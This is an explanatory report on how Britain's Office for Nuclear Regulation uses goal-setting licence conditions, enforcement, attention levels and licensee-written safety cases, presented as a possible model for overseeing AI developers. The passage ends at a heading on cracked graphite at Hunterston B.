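# Goal-setting licence conditions and periodic safety review in UK nuclear regulation, and their fit for AI developers

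## Who regulates nuclear sites in Britain, and what goal-setting means

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain. Nobody may build or run a power reactor there without a licence, and ONR attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence, with the force of law. Most of these licence conditions state an aim and leave the licensee, the company that holds the licence, to work out how to meet it. The licensee writes its own procedures, makes a written case that its plant is safe, and reviews the whole case about every ten years, while ONR's inspectors judge whether the case is sound. This approach is called goal-setting. It is one candidate model for overseeing the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Like nuclear licensees, these companies understand their technology better than the officials who supervise them.

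### What a licence guards against

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments left in the fuel are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction. A large reactor running at 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes roughly 200 megawatts in the first seconds after shutdown and about 15 megawatts after a day, so it still needs cooling to be safe. If the cooling stops and nothing replaces it, the fuel overheats, its metal casing fails, and within hours the fuel itself can melt.

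The barriers around the fuel then determine whether anyone outside the plant gets hurt. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, three cores melted, and some 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Core damage frequency is the estimated probability, per year of operation, that a reactor's fuel suffers severe damage. To calculate it, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, multiply by the probability that each successive layer of protection fails, and add up the results. Suppose a site loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and staff then fail to restore power in time on one occasion in 10.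 That sequence contributes 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one chance in 200,000 per year. A real analysis includes a great many such sequences.

Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long recommended keeping the total chance of core damage below about one in 10,000 per year for each existing reactor and one in 100,000 for each new one. If the roughly 400 reactors running worldwide only just met the limit for existing reactors, core damage would occur at one of them about once every 25 years.

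Core damage frequency is useful for comparing plants, but it depends on judgements such as whether two generators would fail independently. Multiplying their failure rates gives too low an estimate if one wave could disable both. The measure also covers only damage to the fuel, so how much radioactivity would then escape has to be calculated separately.

A serious reactor accident mostly harms people who had no say in the reactor, and the damage can exceed anything its owner could pay, so suing the company afterwards is a poor remedy. Parliament therefore requires operators to get a licence first. ONR's *Nuclear site licensing* explains that, under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence, unless the reactor is part of a means of transport, such as a submarine. Only a corporate body can hold a licence. The licensing regime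 also implements the international rule that operators must have cover for third-party claims.

The duty applies from early in construction. ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), treats installation as starting with the first safety-related construction, typically the first structural concrete, because a badly made foundation could affect safety years later, when the reactor is running.

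The Act covers power stations, fuel factories, reprocessing plants and bulk stores of radioactive matter. ONR's map shows about three dozen licensed sites, including EDF Energy's power stations, a GE Healthcare site at Amersham, the weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield, and many closed reactors that Nuclear Restoration Services is cleaning up. ONR shares the regulation of these sites with other bodies. Separate environmental agencies for England, Wales and Scotland regulate environmental impacts and the disposal of radioactive waste, and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees parts of the military programme.

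### From Windscale to ONR

On 10 October 1957 workers at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, found that the core of a reactor making plutonium for weapons was on fire. Radioactive iodine drifted over the countryside, and the authorities poured away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran the reactor and judged its safety without oversight from any outside inspector.

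Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959, which required operators to obtain a licence and led to a new body of government nuclear inspectors. The Act exempted the Authority, even though the reactor that had burned was the Authority's own. The 1965 Act consolidated the law and remains the basis of licensing.

The goal-setting style owes more to factories and coal mines. In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. His committee reported in 1972 that there were nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. It thought that having so much law did harm, because people at work came to see safety as the inspector's job. The committee wanted fewer detailed rules, and it wanted the main responsibility for safety to lie with the people who create the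 risks and the people who work with them.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put this into law. It gives every employer a general duty to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase still central to British nuclear safety. The nuclear inspectors moved into the new Health and Safety Executive soon afterwards and stayed for nearly four decades. The Energy Act 2013 established ONR as a separate body, and it took over as the statutory regulator in 2014.

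### Two ways to write a rule

Prescriptive regulation specifies the measures a company must take. Goal-setting regulation specifies the result and leaves the company to choose and justify the means. For backup power, a prescriptive rule might require every reactor to have two diesel generators and the operator to test each of them monthly. A goal-setting rule might require the operator to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the fuel stays cool if the site loses its outside power supply.

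The first rule is easy to check. An inspector counts the generators and reads the test log, and the company knows in advance exactly what will satisfy the inspector. Writing the rule is harder, because the regulator must decide that two generators is the right number for every plant it will ever license, including designs that cool themselves by natural circulation and may need no diesels at all. A company could also comply fully and still lose both generators to a flood if it put them in a basement.

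The goal-setting rule moves that work to the company. Its engineers have to find out what could cut the power, choose between diesels, batteries and a different design, and explain why a further safeguard would not be worth having. The company is responsible for hazards such as a flooded basement, even if no official thought of them. But the regulator needs staff who can find the flaws in an engineering argument, and they are scarce and expensive. The company also cannot be sure it has done enough until an inspector agrees. A regulator with weak staff would probably do better with the rule about two generators, because under a goal-setting rule a well-resourced company could persuade it to accept inadequate safeguards.

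No country uses only one style. Britain sets numerical limits on radiation doses in the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, and the United States, which relies more on detailed rules, still leaves some choices to operators. Goal-setting also tends to become prescriptive in practice. Inspectors publish guidance on what they would normally accept, companies learn that following it is the quickest way to get approval, and after some years the guidance works like a set of rules, although Parliament never passed it. How far this has happened in Britain is one of the main points in dispute in the current reform.

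### The Fingleton Taskforce

In early 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, a former competition authority. The Taskforce published its final report that November, making 47 recommendations and calling for a "radical reset". Fingleton, like Robens, was an outsider, and his verdict on the nuclear sector was related to Robens's complaint half a century earlier that there was too much safety law.

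The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), in its published summary, says that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that the present model of regulation and delivery is failing. ONR's account of the findings, excerpted by the campaigning website nuclear-news in *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), is that the framework had come to require more process than the risks warranted: safety cases (the licensees' written arguments) had grown too long, several regulators duplicated one another's work, and regulation had become habitually cautious.

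The Taskforce's conclusions should be discounted somewhat, because ministers had asked it to find ways of approving reactors faster, which made it likely to find regulation too slow. Regulation is also not the only possible cause of the cost. In its response, the government points to the 22 years between the start-up of Sizewell B, Britain's newest reactor, and the start of construction at Hinkley Point C, during which much of the skilled workforce retired or left.

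That response is the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which ministers published on 13 March 2026. They accepted all 47 recommendations and undertook to carry them out by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable. Three changes concern who regulates:

- ONR gets new statutory powers to take account of national security, climate and economic growth.
- The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator merges into ONR.
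- A new Commission for Nuclear Regulation settles questions on which individual regulators cannot agree.

At present, if ONR and an environmental agency want incompatible things from a developer, nobody can settle the dispute for them, and the developer waits while they resolve it. As a stopgap, ONR became the default lead regulator for the sector in March, which ONR's *Taskforce update* (2026) describes as the first step towards the Commission.

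The plan describes the proposed change to ONR's powers in two different ways. One passage would give ONR "the ability to consider" growth, climate and security, while the executive summary proposes a statutory objective "to further the delivery" of the government's goals on all three. Under the first wording, ONR could weigh the benefits of nuclear power but would still be a safety regulator. The second would also give it a duty to further a government programme, which can conflict with its safety role. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, to which Britain is a party, calls for effective separation between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it. Starmer says in his foreword to the plan that "this is not deregulation". He may prove right, but much depends on which wording becomes law.

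So far neither has. The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill on 13 May, in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). In June a member of Parliament asked whether it would arrive before the summer recess. The energy minister, Shanks (2026), said only that it would come when parliamentary time allowed, in a written answer titled *Nuclear Power*. In July barristers were still discussing what the Bill "might" contain, in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*. A different measure, the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), began its passage on 4 November, but its long title mentions radioactive waste and not the nuclear regulators. At the start of December 2026 the Nuclear Regulation Bill had apparently still not appeared. Even on the government's own schedule, the Commission should be fully working only by summer 2028, according to the law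 firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

Progress on the rest is uneven. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, reviewed the 47 recommendations in September and found "significant headway" on only 10. Some items, including clarifications of how to define risk, were more than 90 days overdue. Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, describes 10 recommendations as "implemented", but links to Wangmo's article as the source. Wangmo's weaker wording is therefore more reliable, and the number completed may well be below 10.

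Changes that need no new law have moved faster. A panel to hold government, regulators and industry to the timetable has met for the first time, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that by September ONR had revised its guidance on safety cases, set up a group to coordinate the regulators, and said it supported the Commission. The Environment Agency also backed the reforms, but warned that it would be critical to find enough nuclear expertise to deliver them alongside its existing work. ONR and the environmental agencies also want to cut the assessment of a new reactor design from three or four years to two.

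ONR is also rewriting its Safety Assessment Principles, the published benchmarks its inspectors use to judge safety cases. A public consultation closed on 18 September, and the final text is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

Political pressure continues. In a report on 20 November, the House of Commons energy committee called for regulation to become "more proportionate and less burdensome" and for reform of the rules on where reactors can be built (summarised in nuclear-news, *GB Energy-Nuclear must speed up delivery decisions with a new, higher target*, 2026).

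Eight days earlier, the industry had answered a letter from the Chancellor asking it to change its culture. The reply came from a new forum of chief executives, which ONR itself leads, and listed a move from "resource-intensive periodic reviews to continuous assurance" among the changes already under way. The twelve signatories in nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) include the companies building Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, but not EDF Energy, which runs the existing power stations and must carry out their ten-yearly reviews.

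## The 36 licence conditions and the powers they give the regulator

Licence condition 10 (LC10), on training, is one of the shortest of the 36, and most of the others follow its pattern. It has three clauses. The licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for training everyone on the site who is responsible for work that may affect safety. It must submit for approval whichever parts of those arrangements ONR specifies. It may not alter an approved part until ONR has approved the alteration.

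Arrangements are the licensee's own written procedures. LC10 doesn't specify simulators, exams or classroom hours, so the licensee has to decide what its staff need to know and how to teach them. Because the licensee must both "make and implement" these arrangements, a station breaches the condition if it has an excellent training manual but untrained operators, or if it has competent operators but no system for keeping them competent.

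The approval clauses apply only if ONR chooses to use them. Otherwise the licensee can rewrite its procedures whenever it likes, provided they stay adequate. ONR can therefore leave most procedures to the licensee and block unapproved changes to the few that it would not want a company to change quietly. Approval also makes ONR partly answerable for the wording, which is a reason to use it sparingly.

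ONR can grant a licence once the applicant has arrangements for running the organisation, developing the safety case and controlling construction. The licensee can add arrangements for commissioning and operating the plant later.

### What the conditions cover

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) is a 24-page booklet containing the standard text of all 36 conditions. A few have local variants, such as the version of LC3, on property, that applies to the company running the weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield. ONR numbers the conditions without grouping them, but they fall roughly into seven groups by function.

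| Function | Conditions | Number resting on "adequate arrangements" |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, site boundary, property and records | LC1, 2, 3, 6, 16 | 3 of 5 |
| Nuclear material and waste | LC4, 5, 32, 33, 34 | 2 of 5 |
| Staff, instructions and management | LC8, 9, 10, 12, 17, 36 | 4 of 6 |
| Safety case and internal challenge | LC13, 14, 15, 23 | 2 of 4 |
| Building, changing and dismantling plant | LC19, 20, 21, 22, 35 | 5 of 5 |
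| Running and maintaining plant | LC24 to 31 | 2 of 8 |
| Incidents, emergencies and radiation doses | LC7, 11, 18 | 3 of 3 |

The total is 21 of 36, counting LC17, which uses the slightly different phrase "adequate quality management arrangements". Of the other 15, LC1 only defines terms, and some are still goal-setting, although they state the duty directly. For example, LC27 forbids a licensee to operate a plant unless "suitable and sufficient" safety devices are connected and in good working order, but does not specify how many are sufficient.

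The count therefore understates both how much of the licence is goal-setting and how much paperwork ONR expects. LC23, which covers the limits within which a licensee must run its plant, does not require arrangements. But ONR's *LC 23* (2024), a guide for inspectors, tells them to expect written procedures for complying with the condition.

A few conditions are plainly prescriptive. LC8 lists what warning notices must explain, including the location of emergency exits. LC5 requires the licensee to keep records of nuclear material it sends off the site. It must keep them for 30 years, unless ONR approves a different period. If the material is stolen or lost, it must keep the records for 50 years after the theft or loss.

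LC13, the most detailed of these, requires the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee to advise it on safety. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. Five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, receives every member's name and qualifications, and can require a member to leave. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days.

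The committee only advises, so the company can overrule it. But a company that intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even in part, must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. An engineer's objection that might otherwise have stayed inside the company then reaches the regulator. The weak point is that the committee needs only one independent member, so a company could appoint six of its own managers and a single outsider. However, LC13 also requires the members as a whole to be able to advise independently "so far as is reasonably practicable", which gives ONR grounds to object to such a committee.

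Detailed rules make sense here because the committee exists to check the company's judgement. It could not do that well if the company could choose its members and decide what the regulator was told.

### Six formal powers

The conditions give ONR six kinds of power, which it exercises in writing:

- A specification selects what comes under ONR's control, such as which procedures need approval or which stage of a project must wait.
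- An approval fixes a document in place, as in LC10.
- A consent permits a step that the licensee may not take without it. Under LC3, for example, a licensee needs consent to transfer the freehold of its site.
- A direction is an order. ONR can direct a licensee to halt a modification (LC22) or to carry out a review of safety (LC15).
- A notification tells the licensee something that triggers a duty. If ONR notifies a licensee that it considers a control-room supervisor unfit, LC12 obliges the licensee to take that person out of the role.
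- An agreement relaxes a requirement. Under LC28, ONR can agree to a longer interval between maintenance checks.

ONR often uses its specification and consent powers together. It specifies a hold point in a project, which the licensee may not pass until ONR issues a consent.

Under LC31, ONR may direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within whatever period ONR sets, and the licensee may not restart it without ONR's consent. The condition sets no threshold for using this power, so ONR need not show that the licensee has broken a condition or that an accident is close. LC35, by comparison, lets ONR order a licensee to begin decommissioning only where this appears to be in the interests of safety. A court could overturn a shutdown direction that it found irrational, but the licensee would probably lose income while it waited for the ruling. A licensee that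 earns money only when its reactors run therefore has good reason to settle a dispute with its inspectors before ONR orders a shutdown.

LC36 extends regulatory control from the plant to the company that runs it. The licensee must keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and must treat any reorganisation that may affect safety much like an engineering change. If it wants to merge two maintenance teams, it has to classify the change by its safety significance and write a justification for it. ONR can direct the licensee to halt the reorganisation, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to resume. Few regulators can stop a restructuring on the grounds that it might leave too few people who understand the equipment.

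The condition is stronger on planned changes than on unplanned ones. If experienced staff leave, there is no proposal to classify, so ONR has to rely on the company's general duty to keep adequate resources.

### Powers that come from the company's own procedures

ONR calls the six powers in the licence "primary" powers. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide to how inspectors grant permission for work on a site, describes them as inflexible and often unnecessary for controlling activities. For most everyday control, ONR can instead use "derived" powers, which the licensee writes into its own arrangements. A licensee's modification procedure might state that work in the highest safety category will not start until ONR has agreed to it. Licensees can create derived powers in their arrangements under LC19 to LC22, LC35 and LC36.

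A company probably gives ONR an extra power because ONR could otherwise impose the same hold under the licence itself, which would be more formal and harder to adjust as the project changes. ONR also judges whether the company's arrangements are adequate, and it might not accept a procedure that gave it no say over dangerous work.

A licensee that fails to comply with a primary power commits a criminal offence under the Nuclear Installations Act. Derived powers have no statutory basis, so failing to comply with one is not an offence in itself. But the licensee would be failing to implement its own arrangements, which breaches the condition that required them. ONR could then use its primary powers.

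For significant work, ONR usually exercises a derived power through a formal letter of agreement. ("Agreement" here has a different meaning from the agreements in the licence, which relax a requirement.) For lesser matters, it can release a hold point by e-mail or in the minutes of a meeting, if the company's procedures provide for that. This informality could leave decisions unexplained. ONR revised its guidance from January 2017. RPC's *Revised Guidance on Flexible Permissioning* (2017), an opinion from the committee that checks official estimates of what regulation costs business, records that inspectors must now justify their strategy for issuing permissions and state its scope. The 2023 guide also requires them to record the reasons for releasing even a minor hold point.

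### A modification, step by step

Suppose a power station wants to replace the ageing electronics that start its emergency cooling pumps with a programmable system. LC22 covers any modification to existing plant that may affect safety. LC1 defines "modification" broadly enough to include repairs and changes to the safety case, so the station cannot avoid LC22 by calling the job a replacement.

The station first classifies the change by its safety significance. LC22 requires a classification but lets the company define the categories. A sensible test is how bad the result could be if the engineers got the change wrong. A mistake here could leave a reactor without cooling, so the work goes into the top category.

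The engineers then write the justification. They have to address a hazard that the old equipment did not have, which is that one software error could disable every pump at once. They might propose keeping a simple hard-wired starter as a backup. Specialists outside the project check the justification, and under this station's procedures the nuclear safety committee considers it too.

A company should send its proposal to ONR only after its last internal committee has endorsed it. ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for a decision. When time is short, ONR sometimes takes a mature draft, but its inspectors should not comment on it formally. ONR warns in its guide that early discussions can compromise its independence and lead a company to assume that ONR has accepted an immature proposal. If discussions start too late, though, the company may order equipment before anyone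 has questioned the design, and a safer option may by then be impractical. ONR leaves the lead inspector to balance these risks.

The lead inspector decides how closely to look based on factors such as the hazard, the novelty of the design, the safety margins and the company's record. Specialists in software and electrical systems examine the parts they think matter most. If they are satisfied, the lead inspector sets out the reasons in a project assessment report, a second inspector checks the decision, and ONR issues its agreement.

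That may cover installation only. LC22 requires the arrangements to divide work into stages where appropriate, and ONR might hold the project again before the reactor restarts. The hold would stay in place until the station met conditions agreed with ONR in advance, perhaps a series of tests in which every pump starts on demand and none starts by mistake. ONR can also direct the station to halt the modification, and the station then needs ONR's consent to resume.

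This process depends on how the station first categorises the change. If the station had put the new electronics in a low category, its own procedures might have let the work go ahead without ONR's agreement. Inspectors examine how licensees classify their work, and ONR can call in a proposal that it thinks the company has rated too low, but both safeguards require ONR to notice the problem. A regulator that sees only the work companies label as important has little protection against a company that mislabels its work, whether by mistake or to save time.

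### Inspection and enforcement

Between permissions and ten-yearly reviews, ONR supervises mainly by visiting sites. Its site inspectors spent time at Hartlepool, an EDF power station in County Durham, on 21 days between January and March 2026 (ONR, 2026). In one inspection, a team of specialists checked the plant's seawater cooling system against several licence conditions. They read training records for LC10, looked at the testing of flood alarms for LC27, and viewed the equipment and its maintenance records for LC28. They found no major shortfalls.

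In an inspection like this, inspectors check whether the company's procedures work in one part of the plant and infer from that sample how well they work elsewhere. ONR normally rates what it finds as green, amber ("seek improvement") or red ("demand improvement"), and publishes a record.

When a company falls short, inspectors use ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to decide how severe the response should be. They estimate the risk, identify the standard the company should have met, and derive a baseline level of enforcement. They then adjust that level for the company's circumstances, such as whether it has ignored earlier advice, and for wider considerations such as the public interest. Two companies missing the same safeguard can therefore be treated differently, and the inspector has to record why.

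ONR's mildest response is advice, followed by warning letters, improvement notices (which set a deadline for putting something right) and prohibition notices (which stop an activity). It can also prosecute. At Torness, an EDF station in Scotland, workers overhauling a valve in March 2026 may have been exposed to asbestos. ONR served two improvement notices on EDF and two on its contractor. In July it extended the deadlines because both companies had made progress, according to ONR's *Extensions to improvement notices following asbestos shortfalls at Torness* (2026), and EDF now has until January 2027 to comply with one of its notices.

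Fines are a weak threat to some licensees. In 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 for cybersecurity failings, in a case ONR brought under separate security regulations. Sellafield is state-owned and spends more than £2 billion of public money a year. The publicity probably hurt it more than the fine did. For a commercial power station, losing permission to operate would be far more expensive than a fine or bad publicity.

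### Attention levels, and what happened at Hartlepool

Each year ONR also gives sites an overall level of regulatory attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. ONR's *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels* describes the procedure. The site inspector usually drafts the assessment with colleagues, using evidence on matters such as incidents, enforcement and the company's management. Senior staff then compare sites to keep the judgements consistent. ONR can change a site's level during the year if circumstances change.

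No formula converts the evidence into a level. A site can move to enhanced attention because its hazards are growing or because it raises difficult technical questions, so a higher level does not always mean bad management. A site can move to the top level after a "sustained failure" to fix long-standing problems despite enhanced attention. Under one questionable rule, inspectors who have gathered no evidence on an attribute may note this and rate it as routine, so anyone who sees only the rating cannot tell an uninspected area from a satisfactory one.

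Hartlepool has moved up through all three levels. ONR put it into enhanced attention in April 2025, citing workplace safety, the number of incidents and the production of safety cases. That August it served an improvement notice on EDF after a steam release damaged a worker's hearing (Pashby, 2026, *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*).

In December 2025, after an unplanned outage had shut down both reactors at Hartlepool, an inspector examined how the station was managed. ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026) reports that staff turnover, changes of senior managers and ageing plant had increased the risks, and that the workforce had lost knowledge and experience. Managers could not show that they had adequate controls. The inspector rated LC17, on management systems, red, and the conditions on incidents, supervision and maintenance amber. EDF had many improvement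 plans, and the inspector advised it to reduce them to one that it had the time and resources to deliver.

ONR moved Hartlepool to the highest level of regulatory attention on 24 March 2026. ONR's *Nuclear site moved into significantly-enhanced regulatory attention* (2026) again cites workplace safety and the number of incidents, but the third reason is now that EDF had not made enough of the improvements it agreed to under enhanced attention.

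ONR then suspended until July the formal safety inspections it had planned at Hartlepool, so that managers could spend their time on repairs and improvement instead of preparing for inspectors. It added a second experienced site inspector, and the two continued to observe meetings and how managers made decisions. ONR also left some inspections unrated. A later record published in July, ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026), says that ratings would "only distract" the station, and notes that senior leaders had become better at holding people to account under new managers.

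This is defensible as a way of helping a struggling station, since EDF would have learned nothing new from another red rating. But it leaves outsiders with fewer comparable results when they most need them. ONR also issued no enforcement notices or letters at Hartlepool between January and March, although it rated the station's emergency arrangements amber in that period. People living nearby largely have to trust that informal pressure is working.

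The incident figures are inconclusive. Pashby counts 36 incidents reported between January 2025 and May 2026, 35 of which EDF or ONR had classed as having no safety significance. Events at Hartlepool rose consistently over the year, according to the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report of 8 October 2026, quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). Most concerned workplace safety rather than the reactors, but some harmed workers. The report also finds that companies across the industry report incidents late and use inconsistent thresholds, so a rising count may partly reflect more diligent reporting.

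ONR has maintained throughout that Hartlepool "remains safe to operate". That is compatible with a red rating for management, because the equipment that shuts down and cools a reactor can be sound while the organisation around it is deteriorating. The seawater inspection supports ONR's view, but it covered only one system, and weak management tends to affect equipment later, through skipped or poor maintenance.

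### Who decides what is adequate

LC1 defines "commissioning", "modification" and "safety", among other terms, but not "adequate". The licensee first judges what is adequate, and then an inspector does. If they disagree, the licensee can appeal against an improvement notice to an employment tribunal, and in a prosecution a court decides.

The guidance cannot remove the difficulty. ONR's guide to LC23 gives circular definitions, with "good practice" meaning adequate for compliance with the licence and "below standard" meaning inadequate rigour in applying it. Its more useful parts are specific, such as the instruction to inspectors to check that operators can measure each limit they have to respect, and that anyone could tell whether they had broken it. ONR publishes its guides, so a company can see such expectations before an inspector arrives.

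Inspectors also compare a company's arrangements with relevant good practice, meaning established standards and methods. A new ONR policy lists sources of good practice, from approved codes of practice to international standards, and emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. ONR wants companies to feel free to depart from it if they have a good argument, so that its guidance does not become a set of rules.

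Two inspectors can read the same guidance and reach different conclusions. Inspectors also have an incentive to be cautious, because one who accepts too little may be blamed for an accident, while one who asks for too much mostly costs somebody else money. This helps to explain the habitual caution that the Fingleton Taskforce criticised. Second checks on permissions and the yearly comparison of sites should reduce inconsistency, but if the whole organisation tends to be cautious, its internal reviewers probably will be too.

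The licence does not rely only on the word "adequate". LC13 fixes the make-up of the safety committee, and LC31 allows ONR to stop a plant without first having to show that the company's procedures were inadequate. ONR cannot tell from either condition whether staff follow those procedures. At Hartlepool, EDF displayed its indicators of nuclear safety risk around the site, but it took an inspector's visit to establish that managers were not controlling the risks.

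## The safety case: how the licensee argues that its plant is safe

Two licence conditions deal directly with the safety case. LC23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify in it the limits within which the plant must run. LC14 requires the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases in every phase of the plant's life, and to give ONR copies of any documents it specifies. A licensee whose safety case satisfies LC23 would still breach LC14 if it had no reliable way of producing the next one.

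ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, came out in June 2026 and replaced separate guides on safety cases and on the ten-yearly review. ONR uses "safety case" both for all the documents about a site and for the part that a company submits when it wants to change one piece of equipment. The risk assessment that general radiation law already requires is usually enough where staff on a nuclear site use radiation much as a hospital does, with no significant effect on nuclear safety.

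### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR expects readers of a safety case to be able to trace each claim through arguments to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety. One of ONR's examples is that the fuel stays intact, and so contains its radioactive material, during normal operation and the faults that designers anticipate. An argument for that claim might be that the fuel's metal casing fails only above a certain temperature, that automatic equipment shuts the reactor down well before the casing gets that hot, and that the cooling system then removes the remaining heat. The evidence would include laboratory tests on the casing, temperature calculations from a computer model, reports comparing that model with experiments, and the pumps' service records.

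Setting out the claim, argument and evidence separately makes gaps easier to find. The laboratory tests might be accurate but cover only new casing, while the claim also covers casing that has spent years in a reactor. Or each piece of evidence might be sound while the argument leaves out a fault that disables the pumps and the shutdown equipment together.

Some companies draw a diagram of how their claims are supported, with boxes for the claims and arrows leading down to the evidence. ONR does not require this, and tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation as long as the logic is sound.

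The documents usually form a pyramid. The top level is an overall safety report, which describes the plant, its main hazards, the measures that control them and the risk that remains. This report should make sense on its own. The reports below it cover particular buildings or subjects, and the bottom level contains the analyses, test data, and maintenance and training records. A station manager may need only the top level, but an engineer replacing a valve must be able to trace the safety case's assumptions about that valve.

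### From faults to operating rules

Most of the technical work in a safety case is fault analysis. For every state the plant can be in, including shutdown for maintenance, engineers list what could go wrong, such as a failed pump, an operator's mistake or a flood. They estimate how likely each fault is and how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it. From this they work out what the plant must be able to do, such as stop the chain reaction, and which equipment or people will do it.

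They then test the answer in several ways. In design basis analysis, they check that the plant's safety measures would work against the faults it must withstand, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In probabilistic analysis, they calculate overall figures such as core damage frequency. In severe accident analysis, they assume that the main safety measures have failed and work out what staff could still do.

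A safety case can be too pessimistic. If every engineer adds a margin to figures that already contain one, the result may describe an accident that could hardly happen, and the company may spend its money on the wrong hazard. ONR wants safety cases to allow for uncertainty without adding margins on top of margins.

The analysis produces limits, which the licensee turns into operating rules. ONR calls the link between the two a "golden thread" in ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, and illustrates it with a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. Suppose that analysis shows four canisters in the box to be safe, but cannot show that five would be. The licensee should then set three limits:

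- In normal operation, workers may have only one canister in the box.
- Safety measures must prevent more than two from being there at once.
- The ultimate safety limit is four.

A worker who brings in a second canister by mistake breaks a rule but is still far from causing an accident. The licensee also learns of a lapse in its controls while the lapse is still harmless. If the analysis could justify only two canisters, the second and third limits would both be two, and the licensee would have to show that its other protections made up for the lost margin.

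Rules for a power reactor often have to allow for equipment that is out of action. A station might normally need all four of its emergency feed pumps. Its rules could let it run with three for perhaps 24 hours while staff maintain the fourth, and with two for a shorter time. If the pumps are not back in service by the time limit, the station must begin a controlled shutdown. This format came from the United States with Sizewell B, and EDF's older stations adopted it later. It allows this time because shutting down has risks of its own. However, the link from each time limit back to the safety case can become hard to follow. ONR also warns inspectors to watch for "temporary" rules that have been in place for a long time, since a company could use them to avoid a proper change to its safety case.

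A rule is useful only if operators can tell whether they are obeying it. A safety case may depend on the rate at which heat leaves the surface of the fuel, which operators cannot read directly from their instruments. The rule should therefore limit pressure and temperature, which they can read, with enough margin that a breach would not go unnoticed if an instrument drifted.

Maintenance and training requirements also follow from the safety case. If the argument relies on a pump starting 999 times in 1,000, the company has to test the pump often enough to know whether that is still true. If it relies on an operator opening a valve within half an hour, the company has to train its operators and show that they can do it. Even if the company obeys every rule, it still has a separate legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

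### Who writes the case and who checks it

The licensee owns the safety case because it is legally responsible for safety and because its staff have to use the case. If ONR wrote it, its inspectors would later judge their own work, and the people running the plant might never learn why the plant's limits exist. ONR expects the licensee to understand the assumptions in its case well enough to act on them, and to involve operators and maintenance staff in writing it.

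Licensees often hire contractors to write or review safety cases. ONR accepts this if the licensee keeps enough expertise to specify the work and judge the result. Under the June 2026 guide, a licensee that uses AI to write a safety case or in its safety analysis should disclose where and how it did so, and should check that the output is fit for purpose.

ONR's *LC 14*, the inspection guide for that condition, describes the checks the company should make internally. Colleagues review the case to see whether its authors have found the hazards and used accepted methods. For work in the higher safety categories, there may also be an independent nuclear safety assessment by people from outside both the group that wrote the case and the group that operates the plant. The case then goes to the nuclear safety committee, and then to ONR.

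As with modifications, the amount of checking a safety case gets depends on how much harm a mistake could do, not on the risk estimated in the case. This is a good rule, because a flawed case would probably contain a low estimate, and if checking depended on that estimate, the case would not get the review that might have exposed the flaw.

### From design to decommissioning

A licensee must complete the safety case for each stage of a plant's life before that stage begins. During early design, the case consists mainly of intentions. It identifies the main hazards, sets out the design philosophy and gives reasons to believe that the company could build and run the plant safely. Before construction, the licensee must show that the detailed design meets its safety objectives, because thickening a wall or moving a room is expensive once the concrete has set.

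Before operation, the licensee compares the plant it has built with the one it designed, and tests the systems first without radioactive material and then with it. The operating case contains the full safety argument. The licensee must update it to reflect modifications, equipment failures and new knowledge, and review the whole case periodically. After closure, the case covers the remaining hazards and then dismantling, when workers may remove equipment that earlier versions relied on. The final version supports releasing the site from its licence.

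A licensee may move to the next stage with an unresolved issue if it justifies doing so and has a plan to settle it. This is reasonable for a minor point but easy to abuse. ONR's signs of a poor safety case include shortfalls that the licensee could readily have fixed but put into a future plan with uncertain dates.

### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

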